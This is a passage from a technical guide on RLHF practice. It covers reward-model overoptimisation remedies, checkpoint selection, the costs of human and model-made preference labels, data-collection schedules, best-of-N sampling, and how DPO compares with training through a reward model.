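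| Robust to lowest reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

The ensembles did worse than plain PPO here, which seems to contradict Coste and colleagues. One likely reason is that Coste and colleagues compared gold rewards at the end of a fixed run, when a policy trained against a single reward model may be well past its peak, while Wang and colleagues compared the peaks. Ensembles may therefore do more to slow the decline than to raise the peak, which would make them less useful to a developer who stops in time.

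The regret method's lead is promising, but the policy was very small, and the allowed error sizes were set using a stronger reward model. With every method, the policy could still get worse after drifting too far, so even the best method needs a stopping rule.

### What each remedy costs

These estimates are for the run with 8-billion-parameter models and 1,000-token responses, which takes about 2,300 GPU-hours without a critic:

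| Remedy | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or KL limit | 46 GPU-hours and 16 GB for the reference policy | Restrains good changes as well as bad ones |
| Early stopping | Fresh judgements at each checkpoint | Depends on the quality of the judgements |
| Five reward models instead of one | About 180 GPU-hours, 64 GB, and four more reward models to train | Shared errors remain |
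| Last-layer uncertainty with AdvPO | Almost no compute beyond the KL penalty's | Needs good reference responses |
| Robustness to regret | Almost no compute beyond the reference policy's | Needs a stronger reward model to set the allowed error |

An ensemble adds only about 8% to the GPU-hours, but the extra memory can be harder to provide. An ensemble with different pretraining seeds takes much more compute, because each member needs its own pretrained model. Early stopping is the only one of these remedies that can shorten the run, and it can be combined with all the others.

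For a first run, a KL penalty with early stopping is the sensible default. An ensemble of reward models is worth adding if its members disagree about which of the policy's responses are best.

### Choosing the checkpoint

A developer can find the peak by saving the policy at regular intervals and comparing the saved versions:

1. Save checkpoints at equal numbers of steps. Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so this spaces the checkpoints evenly in √KL.
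2. Sample responses from the new checkpoint and from the best one so far, on about 400 prompts kept out of training.
3. Ask people which response is better, without showing which checkpoint wrote it and with the order randomised.
4. Stop when the new checkpoint no longer wins, and keep the earlier one if the result is close.

With 400 comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is about 2.5 percentage points. If the gold rewards in the worked curve were Bradley–Terry scores, the policy at 4 nats would beat the one at 1 nat 58% of the time, and the policy at 25 nats would beat the one at the peak only 41% of the time, so both differences would be clearly detectable. The policy at the peak would beat the one at 4 nats 51% of the time. 400 comparisons can't detect that difference, but stopping at 4 nats would lose very little. At two minutes per comparison, each checkpoint takes about 13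 hours of human time.

A stronger model can judge responses more often and more cheaply than people can, but it should not share the reward model's training data. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated policies with a larger reward model, then added a separately trained language model as a judge because the larger reward model had learned from the same comparisons as the original. They showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders to cancel any preference based on position. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 had a strong position bias, so they added human labelling. A developer should check the judge against people on some of the latest responses, since the judge may also favour patterns the policy has newly learned.

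Between these comparisons, cheaper measurements can give a warning:

- **Length:** If responses grow steadily longer, compare pairs of similar length. If the new checkpoint's advantage disappears, the policy has mostly learned to write more.
- **Style:** Count repeated openings, headings, lists and apologies, and read a random sample of responses alongside the highest-scoring ones.
- **Agreement between reward models:** Eisenstein and colleagues scored five responses per prompt every 2,000 steps and found that reward models agreed less about their ranking as training went on. The drop was larger when the KL penalty was weak.

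These signs are reasons to bring the next human comparison forward, but they don't prove that quality has fallen. Longer answers may be better, and reward models' scores may diverge even when the improvement is real.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate tends to overstate its quality. If five checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 2.5 points, the winner will look about 2.9 points better than it is, on average. The developer should therefore test the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts before reporting its quality. If the new test confirms the result but the checkpoint is not good enough, the next step is to update the reward model with comparisons of the policy's latest responses, since further training against the old reward model is likely to make the policy worse.

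## Collecting preference labels and keeping the reward model current

A reward model needs new comparisons when the policy starts writing responses unlike those that people have judged. The developer has to decide who compares the new responses, which pairs they compare and when.

### What a human comparison costs

Published prices for one judgement range from a few cents to about $16. At the cheap end, labellers in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) decided whether a single TikTok comment was hate speech. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) priced comparisons of short summaries at a commercial labelling service's rates. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues based their estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 samples.

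Harder material takes longer to judge. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed simple judgements of conversations. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) timed comparisons of two long answers to deliberately difficult questions. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), people compared pieces of code and explained their choices. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers judged legal work.

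| What people judged | Time | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short comment | | $0.08 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| Two short summaries | | $0.67 | *RLAIF vs. RLHF* |
| A conversation, simple choice | 56 seconds | | *PERSONAJUDGE* |
| Two chatbot replies | | $1.30 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Two pieces of code, with reasons | 10 minutes | €2.50 | *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* |
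| Two long answers to a hard question | 7 minutes | | *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* |
| Legal work, judged by lawyers | 5 minutes | $16 | *JudgmentBench* |

The legal figures combine comparisons and rubric scores in about equal numbers. The price is high because the hourly rates were $1,000 for lawyers at partner firms and $125 for the rest.

These prices cover labour only. According to Lambert, a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and lasts about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyers usually have to discard more of the early batches than of later ones because of quality problems, and they must book specialists in mathematics or coding weeks ahead. If a developer discards a fifth of the labels, each usable label costs 25% more.

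Asking labellers for more detail is worthwhile when they have already done the hard reading. For the simple judgements in *PERSONAJUDGE*, collecting people's reasoning added about five minutes to a one-minute task. For long answers, having people mark the passages they liked and disliked added only 36 seconds to a seven-minute task. A language model then rewrote each disliked passage, and each rewrite gave another training pair, for about ten pairs per comparison. The extra pairs are not independent judgements, because they all come from one person's reading of the same two answers.

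### What a model's label costs and loses

A language model can make the comparisons instead. In Banerjee and colleagues' pipeline, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote both responses and a 32-billion-parameter model voted 32 times on which was better. Each comparison cost 1.0 cent for conversations and 1.9 cents for summaries. Voting accounted for nearly all of the cost, so a single vote on a conversation cost about 0.03 cents.

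Labelling with a large reasoning model can cost almost as much as hiring people. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimated that marking up sentiment in text cost at most $0.0025 per example with a self-hosted model but $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro, assuming 10,000 tokens per example. Three crowdworkers together cost £0.41 per example.

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and model-made preference data at equal cost. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Model-made data brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending and then levelled off. With up to $1,000 of human data, which bought 769 comparisons, even the best human dataset for conversation barely improved the models. At $13,000, or 10,000 comparisons, that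 dataset beat the best result from model-made data for two of the three models. On summarisation, human data did not match model-made data at any budget tested.

This result does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the model-made data also contained different responses and the training began by imitating the preferred ones. A language model also judged the results, and it may share preferences with the model that made the labels. However, on 50 comparisons per task, the judge agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other.

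Evidence from reward models is less favourable to model labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) started with a reward model trained on a small seed dataset and added more public comparisons. The average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points when language models alone checked the added labels, and by 2.3 points when people checked them. Showing the language models similar examples that people had already checked raised the score by 0.9 points compared with giving them none.

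The gap widened over eight rounds in an early version of the dataset:

| How the labels were checked | Average score after eight rounds |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 72.2 |
| By language models and a reward model | 74.2 |
| By language models guided by human-checked examples | 79.0 |
| The same, with wrong labels reversed instead of dropped | 83.0 |

Model labels are least reliable when judging a response requires solving the problem, or when the responses are similar in quality. In *HRLAIF* (2024), GPT-3.5's labels on mathematics were right only 56% of the time, and a multi-stage procedure raised this to 80%. *MM-RLHF* (2025) found that GPT-4o was well below human experts at comparing responses, and that people help most when questions are ambiguous or responses are closely matched. Current models are much stronger, so a developer should measure the labeling model's accuracy on a few hundred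 human-labeled comparisons instead of relying on these figures.

How a developer combines human and model-made data also matters. When Banerjee and colleagues pooled the two on a $13,000 budget, the mixture almost always did worse than the better source alone. In one case the mixtures won 52–56% of comparisons, against 59% for human data and 72% for model-made data. A small number of human labels is better used to correct the model's labels, as in Skywork's method.

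### Three schedules for collecting comparisons

The table compares the schedules for the earlier 2,300-GPU-hour example run, assuming eight equal batches of labels for the periodic schedule.

| Schedule | Responses that people compare | Policy training | Labellers' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy's | 2,300 GPU-hours | One large batch |
| Periodic, restarting each round | The previous round's policy's | 10,350 GPU-hours | One batch per round |
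| Periodic, continuing each round | The previous round's policy's | 2,300 GPU-hours | One batch per round |
| Online | The current policy's | 2,300 GPU-hours plus extra sampling | Answers within minutes |

Offline collection is the simplest method, but it wastes labels. If the starting policy almost never cites the tenancy agreement in its messages to the landlord, even 100,000 comparisons may contain few messages that do. The reward model then has little basis for scoring such messages when training makes them common. Reward models trained on comparisons of the policy's own responses also tend to have higher reward variance, as the Pythia experiment showed.

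With periodic collection, people compare the latest policy's responses and the developer retrains the reward model on all the labels so far. Meta collected labels for *Llama 2* (2023) in weekly batches, and Lambert counts 14 stages. Retraining costs much less than labeling. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) reports that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model with adapters on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a GPU that rents for $1.75 an hour, or about $0.0002 per example, compared with $0.50 to $1.00 for human annotation.

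Retraining the policy is more expensive. If the developer starts again from the original policy each time, and the amount of training grows in proportion to the data, round k costs k times as much as round 1. The total for K rounds is then (K + 1)/2 times the cost of one offline run, or 4.5 times for eight rounds. The extra 8,050 GPU-hours cost about $14,000 at $1.75 each, which would buy about 11,000 human comparisons at $1.30 each. Continuing from the previous policy avoids this cost, but the policy keeps any bad behavior that an earlier reward model rewarded.

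Online collection updates both the policy and the reward model after every small batch of comparisons, so human labelling becomes the bottleneck. With batches of 64 and one comparison per labeller, 20,000 comparisons take 313 batches. At one to seven minutes per comparison, labelling alone takes between 5 and 37 hours, during which 64 people must be available and the GPUs are mostly idle. This schedule suits a product whose users choose between responses as they work, or a process in which a model does the labelling.

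### Learning from fewer comparisons

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested all three schedules at Google DeepMind. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model already trained on example answers. They used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science, plus 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

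A simulator stood in for the labellers. It was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human choices. For each pair of responses, it turned its two scores into a Bradley–Terry probability and then drew the choice at random with that probability, so its labels were noisy, as people's are. The team compared four algorithms, each using batches of 64 comparisons:

- **Offline:** Collect every comparison from the starting policy, then train one reward model and one policy.
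- **Periodic:** After every 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons, retrain both models from their starting points on all the data so far, and use the new policy to write the next responses.
- **Online:** Adjust both models after every batch.
- **Information-directed exploration:** Do the same, but choose the pair whose comparison should teach the reward model most.

All four update the policy with a form of REINFORCE. For a response y paired with another response y′, the multiplier on ∇log π(y | x) is

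p − ½,

where p is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people prefer y. A KL-style penalty pulls the policy towards a moving average of its own recent parameters, which lets it drift further over time than a fixed reference policy would.

#### The small positive term

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint limited the damage, but gave worse results than the team's solution, which adds a small positive constant ε to every multiplier. Since the trainer uses each pair in both orders, the gradient from one pair becomes

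(p − ½ + ε) ∇log π(y | x) + (½ − p + ε) ∇log π(y′ | x).

If p is 0.8, the multipliers are 0.3 and −0.3 without the constant, and 0.35 and −0.25 with ε = 0.05. A plausible reason this helps is that an update with equal and opposite multipliers favours only a wider gap in likelihood between the two responses. It can widen that gap while making both responses less likely, which moves probability towards text that the reward model has not scored. The constant counters this by adding a small increase in the likelihood of both responses to the update.

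#### Choosing which pair to ask about

A reward model can predict a 50% preference for two reasons. People may be evenly split, in which case another label adds little information, or the model may have been trained on too few similar comparisons. The exploration algorithm distinguishes these cases with an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the reward model's shared layers.

Each member of the ensemble combines a network with fixed random weights and a network that learns from the labels. Training cancels most of the random differences between members where there are many labels, so the members disagree mainly where there are few. The additional networks increase the number of parameters by well under 5%, and training them does not change the shared layers.

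For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. The algorithm calculates each member's predicted preference for every pair and asks about the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. If all members predict 50% for two nearly identical messages to the landlord, the variance is 0. If half the members predict a 20% preference for a polite message over one that cites the tenancy agreement, and half predict 80%, the variance is 0.09, so the algorithm would ask about the second pair. In the team's example, a question about a comment's sentiment, the least informative pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

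#### What the experiment found

Exploration needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The win rate is the simulator's average preference for the trained policy over the starting one. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work on choosing comparisons had reported reducing the number needed by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts.

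The team also projects that a million comparisons would do the work of a billion collected offline. This thousandfold gain is an extrapolation from the curve

win rate = 1 − ½ (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of comparisons and the team fitted a and b to each algorithm. A tenfold gain at 20,000 comparisons and a thousandfold gain at a million imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million would be about 230. The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest amount of data in the experiment.

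The method uses more compute per label than offline training. After sampling 16 responses to each prompt in a batch, the trainer samples 16 more to each of 64 new prompts for a second policy update. Each label therefore takes 32 responses, compared with 4 for offline training (2 for the label and 2 for the policy update). At matched quality the totals are similar, with 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels using exploration and 800,000 responses for 200,000 labels using offline training. Collecting all 200,000 labels with exploration would take 6.4 million responses.

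This trade is worthwhile when people make the labels. At the earlier example's slow speed of 560 tokens per second, generating 32 responses of 1,000 tokens each costs about 3 cents, while a human comparison costs $1.30. If a model makes the labels for 1 cent each, the sampling costs more than the label.

Three features of the experiment probably make the method look better than it is. The simulator both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the win rate doesn't show where its preferences differ from people's. The simulator also answered instantly, unlike human labelers. And the team developed all four algorithms by trial and error with free simulated labels, whereas a project that relies on people would have to pay for labels used in tuning. The tenfold saving is strong evidence that the choice of responses matters, but it doesn't justify cutting a label budget by 90%.

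### Reweighting old comparisons

A developer who can't collect new labels can still adapt the reward model to the current policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, multiply each comparison's loss by

w = [π(y_c | x) · π(y_r | x)] / [π₁(y_c | x) · π₁(y_r | x)],

where π₁ is the policy that wrote the responses. If the current policy writes the chosen message three times as often as π₁ did and the rejected one half as often, the comparison gets a weight of 1.5. With enough data, the reward model then becomes as accurate on the current policy's responses as its architecture allows.

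In practice, they train the policy on 100,000 samples, retrain the reward model on the same labels with new weights, and continue. Each new stage also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. A larger reward model supplied the gold reward, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons with reference answers that each policy won:

| Task and policy | Standard RLHF | Two stages | Three stages |
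|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Short chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Short chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

Much of the gain seems to come from the new KL reference. In a separate test on Pythia 1B, standard PPO had a win rate of 59.6%, PPO with only the new reference had 67.5%, and the full method had 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three.

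Raw weights vary so much that a few comparisons can dominate the loss, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001. This made the weights almost equal, with even a raw weight of a million becoming 1.014. The experiments therefore support retraining in stages more clearly than they support reweighting. Reweighting also can't supply information that the labels lack. If no labelled message cites the tenancy agreement, reweighting can't reveal whether people like such messages. The method requires the probabilities that π₁ assigned to the labelled responses, which a developer may not have for a public dataset.

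### Reducing the noise in reward-model training

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use unlabelled responses to get a more precise estimate from the same labels. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), first trains a more flexible auxiliary model to predict people's choices. The main model then minimises

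average over labelled pairs of (ℓ − ℓ̂) + average over new pairs of ℓ̂.

Here ℓ is the usual loss on the human label, and ℓ̂ is the expected loss for the same pair under the auxiliary model. The new pairs come from the reference policy and need no labels. If the labelled responses also came from that policy, the two ℓ̂ terms cancel on average, so an imperfect auxiliary model adds no systematic error.

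A simpler estimate shows why this reduces noise. Suppose people prefer the longer message in 60% of 100 labelled pairs. The auxiliary model predicts 55% for those pairs but 50% for 10,000 new ones. The labelled pairs seem to favour longer messages more than usual, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 55 + 50 = 55%. A baseline reduces the noise in a policy gradient in much the same way.

In theory, VRPO helps when the main model is too simple to represent people's preferences, and otherwise makes no difference in large samples. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, a GPT judge preferred VRPO's responses to DPO's in 78–81% of comparisons, and to those of Dr. DPO, the strongest alternative, in 53–64%. The gains were smaller on summarisation, where the labelled responses had not come from the reference policy.

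The main experiments applied VRPO to DPO-style training, so they are only indirect evidence of how it would work with a separate reward model. The extra pairs also come from the reference policy, so they make the reward model more precise where it already has labels but do not help it score new kinds of response that the policy starts to produce.

### When more labels or more rounds add little

More preference data often doesn't help. *Does RLHF scale?*, a 2024 study by Hou and colleagues cited by Asghari and colleagues, found only insignificant gains from much larger preference datasets. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve on the seed model. A reward model trained on all the popular public datasets together scored 68.9, while one trained on the best single dataset scored 69.4. By contrast, about 290,000 checked comparisons were enough for an 8-billion-parameter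 model to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Training with human labels can make a model worse. When Banerjee and colleagues trained three models using the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, all three ended up worse than before. On summarisation, Qwen 2.5 had a win rate of 41% before training, 20% after learning from 230 human comparisons, and 42% after 6,000. If a small batch of purchased labels does not help, the reason may therefore be that the batch is too small.

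Retraining the reward model more often doesn't always help. Ackermann and colleagues got worse results when they retrained it every 25,000 or 50,000 samples instead of every 100,000, probably because they reset the critic each time and it needed time to become accurate. With the smaller chat policy, a third stage lowered the win rate slightly. Lambert warns that a team without a working training pipeline may have to keep collecting comparisons from a policy it doesn't trust, because the contract is still running.

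For a first project, it is reasonable to collect labels in two or three rounds and have people check a sample of any model-made labels. Before buying each new batch, the developer can train one reward model on half of the existing comparisons and another on all of them, then test both on a few hundred human comparisons of the latest policy's responses. If the two are about equally accurate, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to help. If both are inaccurate, collecting comparisons of newer responses or giving the labellers clearer instructions may help.

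## Deciding whether to use policy gradients at all

A developer who has collected comparisons has two alternatives to policy gradients. They can use the reward model to choose the best of several finished answers (best-of-N), or train the policy directly on the comparisons. Both avoid most of the training compute, but best-of-N uses extra compute for every answer served.

### Picking the best of N answers

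A developer can apply best-of-N sampling to live requests without changing the policy. The reference policy generates N answers to each request, and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest.

To see how far this moves the distribution of answers, let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower than a given response. For a random response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N draws has a rank below u with probability u^N, so best-of-N makes a response at rank u more likely by a factor of N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor:

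KL = ln N + (N − 1) · E[ln u] = ln N − (N − 1)/N,

because ln u averages −1/N for the best of N draws. At N = 16 this is 1.84 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. It overstates the divergence when the policy is likely to write the same response twice. If the policy is equally likely to write either of two boiler messages, best-of-16 almost always sends the polite one, and the true divergence is 0.69 nats. For long answers the error is negligible. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats at N = 16.

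The extra answers cost money every time someone uses the system. In the earlier example, writing a 1,000-token answer takes 1.8 GPU-seconds at the slow speed of 560 tokens per second, and scoring it takes 0.04. Best-of-16 therefore adds about 27 GPU-seconds to each answer served. A 2,300-hour training run becomes cheaper after

cost of the run / [(N − 1) · cost of writing + N · cost of scoring]

answers, or about 300,000 at N = 16.

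| N | KL (nats) | Average gain in score (standard deviations) | Highest possible win rate against one answer | Answers until training is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 80% | 1,500,000 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 94% | 300,000 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 98% | 72,000 |

The gains are calculated for normally distributed scores. The win rates use Beirami and colleagues' limit of N/(N + 1). The chosen answer counts as a win whenever the reward model gives it a higher score, regardless of what people would think of it.

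Faster generation reduces the compute needed for training as well as for best-of-N, which limits how far the break-even point moves. At 5,000 tokens per second, the training run takes 460 GPU-hours, and best-of-16 uses less compute in total for the first 450,000 answers or so. A service with 100,000 requests a day would pass either break-even point within a week. The break-even point comes later if training runs fail or if the trained policy's answers are worse than those from best-of-16. With best-of-N, users also have to wait for the slowest of the N answers to finish before they see the first word.

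Best-of-N therefore suits rare, valuable requests. It can also test a reward model with little compute. If people don't prefer the answer it scores highest out of 16 to a random one, training against that reward model is unlikely to help.

### Fine-tuning on the best samples

A developer can instead generate the extra samples once, during training. The policy writes N answers to each training prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the policy then trains on the chosen answers as if people had written them. Meta did this for Llama 2. With 100,000 prompts and N = 16, sampling and scoring would take about 810 GPU-hours in the example, and one pass of training on the chosen answers would take about 3 GPU-hours.

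One round can at most move the policy to the best-of-16 distribution, but a second round starts from there. If the policy imitated perfectly, the best of 16 answers from the new policy would have the same distribution as the best of 256 from the original, since (u^16)^16 = u^256. Two rounds would then need 32 samples per prompt to reach that distribution instead of 256. In practice, imitation is imperfect, and repeated selection exploits the reward model's errors, as policy gradients do.

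Fine-tuning on the best of 16 answers also discards the other 15, and it trains the policy to copy the best one even if all 16 were poor. A policy gradient with a baseline instead makes below-average answers less likely.

### Deriving direct preference optimisation

DPO, the method from 2023 that trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, starts from the policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward:

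π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective shows that, for any policy π,

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the KL divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the optimum. In the boiler example with β = 1, the weights e^1.2 and e^0.2 give the polite message a probability of 73%, as in the table at the start.

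Nobody can compute Z(x), because it runs over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry loss subtracts one score from the other. With the policy being trained in place of π*, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log[π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] ).

Each training step moves the policy in the direction

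β (1 − p) · [∇log π(y_c | x) − ∇log π(y_r | x)],

where p is the probability that the policy's own log ratios assign to the choice people made. Suppose people prefer the polite message 73% of the time. Once the policy also sends it 73% of the time, pushes of 0.27 towards it in 73% of comparisons balance pushes of 0.73 away from it in the other 27%. DPO stops at π*, without ever having sampled a message.

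### What DPO saves

DPO uses no rollouts, separate reward model or critic. In the example, one pass over 100,000 comparisons of 1,000-token answers takes about 9 GPU-hours, compared with 2,300 for the policy-gradient run. DPO still requires labels, policy updates and the reference policy's log-probabilities, which need computing only once. The final policy still needs human checks, because DPO can also overoptimise.

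DPO's loss only contains responses that people have compared. If none of them cites the tenancy agreement, training may still make responses that cite it more or less common, and nothing in the loss corrects this. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) therefore advises against DPO when the comparisons cover the possible responses poorly. With policy gradients, the reward model and the KL penalty apply to whatever the policy currently writes, although the reward model may score unfamiliar responses inaccurately.

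### Why training through a reward model should not help

The reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO. Processing data can lose information but not add any, and the policy's own samples contain no new information about what people prefer. By this argument, training a policy against a reward model should at best match DPO.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that training a policy against a learned reward model gives the same policy as training it directly on the comparisons, however few comparisons there are. The proof assumes that reward models and policies can represent the same set of reward functions, and that each stage of training finds the exact optimum.

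They then tested whether the equality holds in practice, using Pythia models and a dataset of summaries. The reward model and the policy started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same human comparisons. In online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the top and bottom ones with the DPO loss. Offline DPO used the same loss and settings on the human comparisons, so only the training pairs differed. The online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge and three runs of each method. Online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, with no new human labels.

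### A scorer may be easier to learn than a writer

Swamy and colleagues tried to rule out the likely explanations. A second pass of offline DPO did not close the gap, so extra training steps weren't the reason. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that more samples make the optimisation easier. The online step still helped when all the comparisons came from one policy, so the benefit didn't depend on giving the reward model unusually varied data.

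Their preferred explanation is that judging a good answer can be simpler than writing one. Checking a route through a maze only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A reward model reads a finished summary and gives one number. In DPO, the log ratio at each token has to reflect everything that might follow, much as a critic's prediction does. If the reward model is simpler, it can be learned from fewer comparisons, and reinforcement learning then only has to find a policy that scores well under it.

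This predicts that the advantage should disappear when scoring is no easier than writing, and the team tested it in two ways. They first limited summaries to two words, and online training added about one percentage point. They then replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. Scoring on that measure requires the reference summary, and a model that has the reference could output it. Online training brought no improvement in this test, while another pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

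The explanation also predicts that the gap should close with unlimited comparisons, but it stayed roughly constant at every dataset size tested. The evidence comes from small models on one kind of task, and none of the runs used policy gradients. It is stronger evidence for training with a reward model than for any particular algorithm.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares training through a reward model with DPO theoretically. With unlimited data, training through a reward model does at least as well as DPO when the reward model can represent people's preferences but the policy cannot represent the optimum. DPO does at least as well when the policy can represent the optimum but the reward model cannot represent people's preferences. If both models are limited in the same way, the two methods perform equally well, and an online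 version of DPO can outperform both.

With limited data, the reward model can have an advantage even if neither model is too small. In a two-token task that the team constructed, preferences depend on k of an answer's d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error shrinks like k·log(d)/n, while DPO's cannot shrink faster than d/n. For k = 10 and d = 10,000, the numerators are about 92 and 10,000. But reaching the faster rate requires an impractical search over sets of features, and the practical method the team analysed converges more slowly.

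Their experiments with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model, agreed with the theory. The reward-model route did better when half of the policy's layers were frozen, and DPO did better when most of the reward model was frozen. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model also learned preferences more accurately than DPO did, especially when there were fewer comparisons.

### Where direct methods keep up

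In the original DPO paper, GPT-4 gave DPO a win rate of about 61% on summarisation, compared with 57% for PPO, with models of up to 6 billion parameters (*Large Language Models*, 2026). Shi and colleagues suggest that a weak reward model helped DPO in some of the DPO paper's comparisons. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports that PPO did better on Anthropic's HH dialogues, with 42% wins to DPO's 30% and 28% ties.

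DPO can also suit a task that consists of choosing between alternatives. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to write plans for a game-playing policy. The policy succeeded 21% of the time when the model was trained with DPO and 18% when it was trained with GRPO, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

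Better preference data may matter more than the choice of method. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites an earlier study in which better preference data improved results by 8%, while replacing DPO with PPO improved them by 2.5%.

Noisy labels can reverse the ranking of methods. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on HH prompts. A larger reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. Iterative DPO trained a reward model on the labels, used it to rank the policy's new responses, and repeated this for three rounds. The last method in the table also trained a reward model, but used it only to replace each yes-or-no label in the original data with a probability, so it needed no new responses. Each score is the average of the win rates against the starting policy and against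 the dataset's preferred responses.

| Method | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |
| DPO with the reward model's probabilities | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |

With clean labels, using the reward model's probabilities alone closed half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. With 45% of the labels flipped, the reward model was nearly useless, and three rounds of training on its rankings made the policy far worse. On models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using probabilities improved DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by only 2.5 and 1.1 points.

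### Fresh samples or a different loss

Most comparisons of DPO with policy gradients change both the loss and the data, because DPO trains on old responses while PPO or GRPO trains on new ones. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*.

Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The chat runs used 1,000 real user prompts and an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and the mathematics runs used an automatic check. Offline DPO also used these rewards, to form pairs from the starting policy's responses, so the runs differ in the loss and in how old the responses were, but not in the source of the reward.

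| Method | Policy used for sampling | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | The starting policy | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | Updated every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Updated every step | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

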